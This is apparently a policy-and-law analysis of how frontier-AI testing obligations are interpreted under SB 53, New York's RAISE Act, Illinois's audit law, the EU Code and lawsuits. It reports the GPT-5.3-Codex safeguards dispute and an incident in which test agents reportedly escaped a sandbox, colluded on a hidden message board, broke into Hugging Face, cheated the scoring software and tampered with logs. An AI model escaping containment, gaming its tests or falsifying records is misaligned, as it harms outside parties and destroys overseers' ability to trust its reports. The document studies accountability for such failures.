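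The ban has an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a logging error had convinced the staff that they had run all 500 attempts, the exception might protect the announcement. It would not excuse the missing 300 attempts, because it does not apply to the duty to comply.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. A rival, a customer or a watchdog group can only complain and hope the office acts. The penalties are also small for a large company. If its annual revenue is $20 billion, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be 600 times as much. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether shortfalls in 30 tests were one violation or 30.

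By the measure of binding force used here, SB 53 creates a full legal obligation, which the courts interpret once the Attorney General sues. But each developer chooses how precise its own obligation is.

### Does this reward vague promises?

A second developer might promise an "appropriate" number of attempts and run 20. It would have tested a tenth as much as the first developer but would be much harder for the Attorney General to sue. SB 53 therefore gives every company a reason to remove numbers from its framework.

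Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-makers. This doesn't show that SB 53 made the frameworks vague, and Anthropic had begun loosening its own commitments in 2024, before the law existed.

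Companies can also keep their most specific promises out of the document they designate for legal purposes. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists particular safeguards for each capability threshold, while its Frontier Governance Framework has similar thresholds but mostly promises "appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond current legal requirements.

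A court might not accept that division. SB 53 defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The word "protocols" also limits how vague a framework can be. A few pages of reassurance with no procedures might not comply, and failing to publish a compliant document is itself a violation.

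The ban on misleading statements is broader than the duty to comply. It covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a blog post or a voluntary policy, so a developer still can't misrepresent a promise it has moved to another document. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU, that document must also meet the EU Code's requirement for measurable risk tiers.

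The state does not routinely inspect test records, so all of these limits depend on somebody noticing a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower rules are fairly strong. Staff who manage catastrophic risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must give them an anonymous channel for reporting internally.

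*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends the basic design of SB 53. They argue that regulating too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a framework must be, and they accept that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some of the report's contributors have since joined organizations it concerns, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

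### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement over one row of a table showed how hard such a promise can be to interpret. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

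The safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. In the OpenAI table, the row for High cybersecurity describes the risk in one column and lists the safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and adds no other condition. The Midas Project read this to mean that a High rating was enough to trigger the requirement.

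OpenAI relied on the column describing the risk, where the danger that a model could get around the company's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were compulsory only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

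| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cyber ability | High cyber ability together with long-range autonomy |
| Textual support | The safeguards column has no autonomy condition | The risk column mentions both abilities |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI needed the safeguards | OpenAI did not need them yet |

OpenAI's reading is possible, since the column's heading describes the safeguards as specific to a risk, and it makes some sense to require them only when that risk is present. But the same framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, under which OpenAI would require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry. Under The Midas Project's reading, both passages serve a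 purpose, and that reading is more natural for a column headed with safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, also saw no ambiguity.

How the framework is read probably decides the case. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the framework required safeguards for internal deployment, OpenAI would struggle to show that it had them.

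Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its testing is open to question. The company admitted that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and had relied on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. The system card reports that the American testing centre, then called CAISI, saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This does not prove long-range autonomy, which by OpenAI's definition includes successful social engineering where an attack needs it. But OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, and it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker.

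The good-faith exception would protect OpenAI's public statements that it had complied, if its reading of its own framework was honest and reasonable. A court could still find that OpenAI had misread the framework and failed to comply. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they might treat a framework similarly, though no court has said so. A developer could reply that the state should not punish it for breaking an unclear rule.

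Only the Attorney General could have brought the question to court under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling has followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose and change their own plans as long as they follow them and don't lie about them.

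The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that, on their reading of the framework, the models involved appeared to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the suit has not settled what the disputed row about High models meant.

### New York's rule-making office

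New York comes closer to letting the state itself interpret the testing duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

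The amendments brought New York's act close to California's SB 53. Davis Polk explains that large developers must publish, implement and follow a framework, so New York, like California, holds a developer to its own account of how it tests. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies differences in incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight.

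The most important difference between the New York and California laws for interpretation is oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules. California has no equivalent for testing. Its Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of the state's, but SB 53 gives it no general power to specify what a framework must contain.

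The New York office could, for example, issue a rule requiring every framework to state how many times a developer runs a test and how it counts refusals. If the rule was within the office's powers, developers would have to follow it even before a court had interpreted the law. The office could also do very little, or ask only for clearer paperwork, so developers won't know how demanding any public standard will be until the office writes one.

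### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. A developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

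*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits compare a company's conduct with its own standards. An auditor could find that a developer had promised 500 attempts and run 200, but would not have to decide whether 500 was enough. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to choose between the two readings, which would at least put an outsider's interpretation on record. But an annual audit might come months after the release, and the developer chooses and hires the auditor.

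| State law | Main start date | Independent audit | Who can interpret the duty from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Not required | The courts, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Not required | An office that can make rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Every year | The auditor, for each audit |

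On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) described the verification organisations as bodies that could assess AI systems and models.

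Under both laws, a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer followed its framework would probably qualify, while a simple test of a model's virology skills probably would not. The registry could keep out incompetent auditors, but neither law as reported adds an audit requirement to SB 53. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create California-specific standards while national and international ones were still developing.

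That concern about conflicting rules is weaker for the three frontier laws because they are so similar. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that they have created a national compliance standard in practice, since a developer that releases a model nationwide must satisfy all three states. For now, their common requirement is that a developer have a framework and follow it. New York's rules and Illinois's auditors could still lead to different interpretations of the same commitment in a developer's framework.

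### How federal action could displace the states

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way wherever federal law preempts it. It also gives way if it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could apply without any vote in Congress. If an agency's contract required a developer to keep certain test results secret, the developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to publish a summary of them.

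President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It did not offer a testing standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order. By March, according to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

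If a federal law cancelled the state laws without replacing them, developers' frameworks would become voluntary promises again, unless other laws made them binding. The state penalties for breaking a framework, the Illinois audits and New York's power to make rules would all disappear. A federal law that replaced the state laws with federal testing could be stricter, depending on what the federal evaluator was allowed to do.

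OpenAI proposed a replacement in September 2026, calling for mandatory national requirements, including common rules for testing and independent assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but argued in August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, that the law should go further. One expert suggested to Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

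Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing centre would have to evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The centre's budget would therefore matter as much as its legal powers. If it could evaluate only four of six submitted models by the deadline, the other two could be released without a completed evaluation, even though the law called the evaluation mandatory.

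In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, while California plans to register auditors. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court would therefore have the final say on stopping a release, but it would rule on the danger and not on whether the developer had tested enough.

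The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic accepted that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A clause that overrode every state rule on catastrophic risk would override SB 53, while one limited to conflicting test requirements might leave in place developers' duty to follow their own frameworks.

The November elections changed who will negotiate that wording, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Trump wants Congress to override the states, and Democrats can now ask for enforceable federal testing in return.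 Until the two sides agree, or a court strikes down the state laws, developers have to plan for New York's rules in January and the Illinois audits a year later.

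## Can a court find testing inadequate after the event?

A court can rule on a developer's testing even if no law mentions testing. General laws against carelessness, deception and public nuisance apply to AI companies. On 16 November 2026, California used two of them to sue OpenAI over a test that went badly wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some experimental models could hack by running them as agents inside a "sandbox", a computing environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days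 later, from Hugging Face.

The direct damage was limited. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked there for six days in total and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently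 did so to learn how the scoring software for their test worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Such tampering could cause trouble in court, because the logs are the main record of what happened. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, so a judge would need experts to say which records to trust.

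### A test can do harm

Most interpreters ask whether a test would reveal a danger before release. At Hugging Face, the test caused the harm before OpenAI had released the experimental models. Adequate testing must therefore also be safe to run.

Good elicitation conflicts with containment because it often means removing a model's refusals and giving it powerful tools and plenty of time, all of which make an escape more dangerous. Britain's AISI had its own incident under similar conditions.

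California criticises OpenAI for deliberately omitting or removing safeguards while experimenting with its models. But if a court treated that as a fault in itself, developers would have a legal reason to test models with their safeguards on, and they would learn less. The state has a better argument if it says that a developer who removes a model's safeguards must contain the model more securely. Its complaint leaves room for that argument, because the state also objects to the "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and the lack of oversight.

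### California's allegations

In San Francisco Superior Court, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it under two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law lets the state stop a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. The state has not yet had to prove any of its claims.

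The California Attorney General's Office first claims, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, and that they sometimes deceived people or took destructive steps to finish a task. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

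The last allegation matters most, because a general warning about AI hacking doesn't show that OpenAI could have prevented this particular attack. If staff saw the signs and ignored them, they took a known risk, which would support the state's charge that OpenAI acted "knowingly". If they missed the signs, the monitoring was poor, but the state would find it harder to prove knowledge.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the complaint, including the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its passwords and keys. According to the state, OpenAI and others identified such attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. These attacks are therefore better evidence of weak monitoring than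 of what OpenAI knew in July.

The second claim is that OpenAI misled the public. The state says the company promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes that would stop its models from breaking out, but that its controls were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That gap proves deception only if OpenAI implied that the public list was complete, or if what it left out made its other assurances misleading. OpenAI may have left out incidents because they were trivial or because it was still investigating them.

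Third, California alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state uses this mainly to show that the company's public assurances were untrue. That is easier to prove than a failure to meet a general testing standard, because the court only has to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. For the same reason, other developers would learn little about how to test from a ruling on this point.

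Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay penalties, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the violations.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company also said that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

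A judge may decide that the later improvements make a sweeping order unnecessary, but they don't settle whether the controls were inadequate in July. California's rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove earlier fault, since companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. The state therefore can't just point to the more isolated test environments that OpenAI promised in August as proof that it should have had them all along.

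The remark about other labs has some support. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. But this evidence could hurt OpenAI as well as help it, because if OpenAI knew before July that agents were escaping elsewhere, an escape at OpenAI was easier to foresee.

### The missing claim under SB 53

SB 53 was already in force in July, but the caption of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists deceptive acts, unfair acts and public nuisance as the grounds for the unfair competition claim, with no mention of SB 53.

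This doesn't mean Bonta has decided that OpenAI complied with SB 53. He says OpenAI has withheld details, and he could ask to add a claim later. In September, his office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Some of the policies OpenAI allegedly broke may also be internal rules outside its published framework, and SB 53's duty to comply doesn't cover those.

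The choice of law affects both the penalty and the ruling. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| If the court counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control the state says OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
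| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer misled, if there were 100,000 | 100,000 | $500 million |

The customer figure is invented, but in other consumer cases California courts have counted the people who received a misleading statement. The general laws may also work better for changing how OpenAI tests, because a court can order a company to stop a nuisance, whereas SB 53 relies on fines.

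If SB 53 stays out of the case, the judge will not need to decide what OpenAI's framework required. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, would remain unresolved even if California won.

### What would a reasonable developer have done?

In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have in the same position. Florida listed negligence among its main claims when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June (PPC Land, 2026). California hasn't, but its suit raises similar questions because courts deciding whether something is a public nuisance usually ask whether the interference was unreasonable.

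In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested one test for reasonable care. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

Suppose a better sandbox costs $3 million and cuts the chance of an escape from 10% to 2%. If an escape would cause $50 million of harm, the sandbox prevents an expected loss of $4 million (8% of $50 million), and a reasonable developer would buy it. If the harm would be only $30 million, the expected saving is $2.4 million, and the developer could reasonably decline. But nobody has reliable figures for how often agents escape or how much damage they would do, so expert witnesses would argue over the numbers.

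Courts often look to what other companies do as an easier guide. If most developers let agents reach the internet through the same kind of filter, a developer that also used one could argue that it took normal care. The Frontier Model Forum's reports could help show what was normal. A rival's published framework could show that a stricter precaution was available, and the developer's own framework could show that it understood the risk.

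Custom is only evidence of reasonable care, however. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Hand decided with two other judges in 1932. Two tugboats had lost coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. The owner argued, correctly, that tug companies did not generally supply radios; only one line did. The court still held the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. He concluded that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

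OpenAI's point about other labs is therefore not decisive. Only a handful of companies lead frontier AI, and if all of them used insecure sandboxes, a judge could find them all careless. But the comparison with the tugs also helps OpenAI. Radios were cheap and worked well, while California would have to identify a precaution that was available in July and would probably have stopped the agents. Closer monitoring is the obvious candidate, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

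A company's own rules can also be evidence of negligence. If OpenAI required staff to watch every cyber test and nobody watched this one, breaking that rule would suggest carelessness. But courts don't treat internal rules as the legal standard, so a company benefits less from making vague promises under negligence law than under SB 53. A company with no such rule could still lose a negligence case for failing to monitor at all.

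### The other lawsuits

Four days before California sued, four non-profits filed a broader case in the same court: Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Besides the Hugging Face incident, they cite others such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

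This case faces two obstacles that California's doesn't. First, private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, which the Attorney General doesn't have to show. The groups might meet that test by showing that they diverted staff to deal with the threat, an argument that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case about a doctors' association. Second, the groups are asking for far more than safer test environments. A judge who found that all five developers had poor controls could still order them to fix the controls and let development continue.

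Most of the other litigation has little to do with dangerous-capability tests. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight states and five private plaintiffs brought new cases against the company in one week in October. The states accuse OpenAI of harming children and deceiving adults, among other things. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT.

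| Plaintiffs | Date in 2026 | Defendants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Harm from ChatGPT, including a negligence claim |
| Eight other states, separately | 14 October | OpenAI | Harm from ChatGPT |
| Four non-profits | 12 November | Five developers | Agents acting beyond human control |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI company and foundation | Unsafe testing and misleading assurances |

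The ChatGPT cases could still influence testing. If a jury found that OpenAI should have tested how the chatbot responds to suicidal users, other companies would probably start running that test. But a ruling on chatbots and teenagers would not establish how many attempts a developer should make in a simulated cyberattack.

Other states may act too. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in August that it had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. The two San Francisco cases are only weeks old, and neither has produced a ruling on whether anyone's testing was adequate.

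### How a court differs from a regulator

A judgment against OpenAI would bind the company more firmly than anything in its framework, because a judge could order specific controls on future tests and punish OpenAI for disobeying. Other developers would not have to follow the order, and a California trial court's decision isn't binding precedent for other courts, though a published decision from an appeal court would bind California's trial courts. Even a trial ruling could influence other developers, who would not want to be sued over the same kind of sandbox.

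A court can also compel a company to produce evidence. METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days with the company's agreement, whereas Bonta's lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents. This could produce the fullest account of a frontier test that any outsider has had, although OpenAI could ask the judge to keep trade secrets sealed.

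But courts are slow. In 2000, a group of California local governments brought a public nuisance case over lead paint. It settled for $305 million in 2019, after a trial and an appeal. A case over AI testing could move much faster and still end long after the models involved were obsolete. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can ask about a model while the developer is still selling it, and the European Commission can issue guidance for every provider at once.

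A judge also decides only the case that the parties bring. California's suit concerns containment, monitoring and honesty, so the judge has no reason to consider whether OpenAI's biology tests are adequate. Cases tend to follow visible harm, so a developer that tests carelessly but has no serious incident may never face a court. When a case does follow an incident, judges and juries already know the outcome and have to guard against hindsight, because a risk looks more obvious after it has happened.

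The parties may also settle before any ruling. In August, Meta settled with state attorneys general over claims that Bernard and Hendrix say resemble many of those in the October suits against OpenAI. OpenAI could agree to pay a penalty, isolate its tests better and let inspectors in, without admitting fault. This might improve its testing considerably, and other developers might copy the terms, but no judge would have decided whether the July tests were adequate.

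## Would one testing programme satisfy every interpreter?

This section compares how the interpreters would judge the same case. The case and its figures are invented, but the rules are real, as they stood in early December 2026.

### An invented developer and its tests

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold and twenty times the EU's. It spends ten working days testing the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. One outside evaluator takes part for a week, using a version with the safeguards off. The developer counts refusals as failures, and every score is below the developer's thresholds. By the time testing ends, its own staff have been using the model for a month. It releases the model in California and the EU in December 2026.

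The developer has signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. In its own published framework, it promises to test for the same three dangers before release, and to review whatever results exist before staff use a model widely. It says it "may" invite outside evaluators. The framework doesn't mention refusals or the length of the tests.

### How each interpreter would judge it

The developer ran the tests it promised, so it passes under its own framework and its leadership can approve the release. This verdict depends on the framework's loose wording, and the same programme could have failed under a stricter framework.

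The Frontier Model Forum's reports only offer advice, so they contain no rules for the programme to break. The developer did ignore the advice to separate what a model can't do from what it refuses to do, but the Forum would do nothing about that.

An auditor using the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* would fail the programme, because it falls short of AAL-1, the recommended minimum. Switching off the safeguards gave the evaluator a better view of the model than most outsiders get, but an AAL-1 audit takes at least a few weeks and draws on internal documents and staff interviews. The auditor could publicly report that the programme fell short, but the developer could still release the model.

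Neither AISI nor the American centre, CAISI, has published a pass mark, so nobody can say whether the programme would satisfy them. The developer didn't send them the model and wasn't required to. Both could still test the public version later.

Executive Order 14409 provides no public answer either, because the cyber threshold for a "covered" model is classified. The developer broke no rule by skipping the federal review, and its biological tests are irrelevant to that review. Officials could still ask the developer to limit the release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

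The programme would pass under California's SB 53. The company counts as a large frontier developer, but the law sets no minimum testing time and no rule for refusals, and the developer kept to its framework. If its published summary presented the refusals as proof that the model lacked dangerous abilities, the Attorney General could call that materially misleading. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, less than five hours of this company's revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts that cap with an earlier bill, which allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation. If the computing for this model had cost $150 million, that maximum would have been $15 million.

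New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply until 1 January 2027. The developer would probably pass Illinois's audits too when they begin in 2028, because they will check only procedures. But from January 2027, according to METR's (2026) comparison of the frontier laws, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file, and it risks a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one.

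The testing programme fails most clearly under the EU's Code, which requires every signatory to assess four dangers. This developer never tested for one of them, harmful manipulation. It also tested for biological weapons but not for the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that the Code puts in the same category. These omissions are enough for the programme to fail, however good the other tests were.

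The Code gives 20 working days only as an example, so the ten days matter less than they seem to. The evaluator's week is harder to defend. Samwald and colleagues require an outside evaluator to have significant expertise in the danger it tests for, so this one would need expertise in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and would have to test for all three in five days.

The refusals are also a problem because a signatory's Model Report must compare the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model's abilities fully brought out. Scores lowered by refusals can't show the latter. The developer can't argue that it had no better version to test, because it gave the evaluator one without safeguards.

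The month of internal use is harder to judge. The Code's definition of "use" includes a signatory's own use, which may not go ahead if the risks are unacceptable. But lighter tests can be enough until release, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. This developer didn't evaluate its model for the ability to automate AI research, which signatories must do for models they use internally if the Act covers unreleased models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

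None of these faults would automatically block the release. The AI Office could find them in the Model Report and ask questions, and the Commission could eventually impose a fine of up to $60 million (3% of turnover). If the developer had declined to sign the Code, the Commission would have to decide whether the clear failure was still a failure, because Article 55 doesn't list the four dangers or mention refusals.

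A court can't judge the programme until somebody sues, and that usually takes visible harm. In a lawsuit, the month of internal use would matter most. If the model had broken into another company's servers in the second week, a judge would want to know why staff were using it before testing had finished. Complying with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) would not protect the developer, because its duties add to those in other laws and leave existing legal remedies intact.

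### Changing the access and the promise

Even if the evaluator got four weeks, several versions of the model, the relevant internal documents and interviews with key staff, the framework would still say only that the company "may" invite outsiders.

The auditor's verdict changes from fail to pass, at least at AAL-1. California's verdict stays the same because the developer has done more than it promised. In the EU, the extra time removes one fault. The evaluator could also rerun the refused tasks on the version without safeguards, which would remove another fault if the developer used those results. The developer would still fail there for leaving out manipulation.

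Next, suppose the framework had promised those four weeks and the developer allowed only one. The model, the tests and the evaluator's week are unchanged, but California's verdict changes from pass to fail because the developer has broken its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue. The EU would find a further fault, since signatories must carry out the measures in their frameworks. A court could also compare the company's conduct with its promise, which is the kind of comparison the California Attorney General's Office is making in its suit against OpenAI. The auditor's verdict would still be fail, because the promise gave the evaluator no more access to the model.

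If the developer promised the four weeks and allowed them, California would pass it again. SB 53 compares the developer's promise with what happened, while the audit scale measures only what happened. The EU considers both.

Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, before the amendments. That version required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that wording, a court could have found the programme inadequate even if the developer had promised nothing in its framework.

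### The interpreters side by side

Published comparisons mostly cover the laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that frontier rules largely agree on methods such as risk assessment and transparency but differ on what to govern. In METR's comparison, for example, the state laws cover models that commit murder, extortion or theft by themselves, while the EU's Code covers harmful manipulation. The state laws also require developers to publish their frameworks. Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office the full text but publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce a risk.

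Other comparisons are between the Code and developers' own frameworks. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The Code requires signatories to have both. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter that summer, but METR did not find conditions for halting development in its framework. xAI may have given the AI Office a different document. In a table, the Future of Life Institute notes that the safeguards in xAI's framework did not correspond to its thresholds, and lists no public framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

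The table below also includes the bodies that have no law behind them.

| Interpreter | Source of authority | Precision | Who can change the reading | Sanction | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its framework | Control of the model | Varies | Its leadership and board | Damage to its reputation | The European Commission or a court |
| Frontier Model Forum | Acceptance by peers | Low on how much to test | Its members | None | Any developer, for itself |
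| Outside auditors | Expertise | Varies by audit | Each auditor | A critical report | The developer |
| AISI and CAISSI | Expertise and government backing | Exact results, no pass mark | Their governments | None | The developer, by ignoring it |
| US federal review | Presidential order | Classified | The NSA director or the president | None in the order, but export controls in June 2026 | Congress or the courts |
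| European Commission | AI Act | High on process, low on results | The Commission, through guidance | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model | The EU's Court of Justice |
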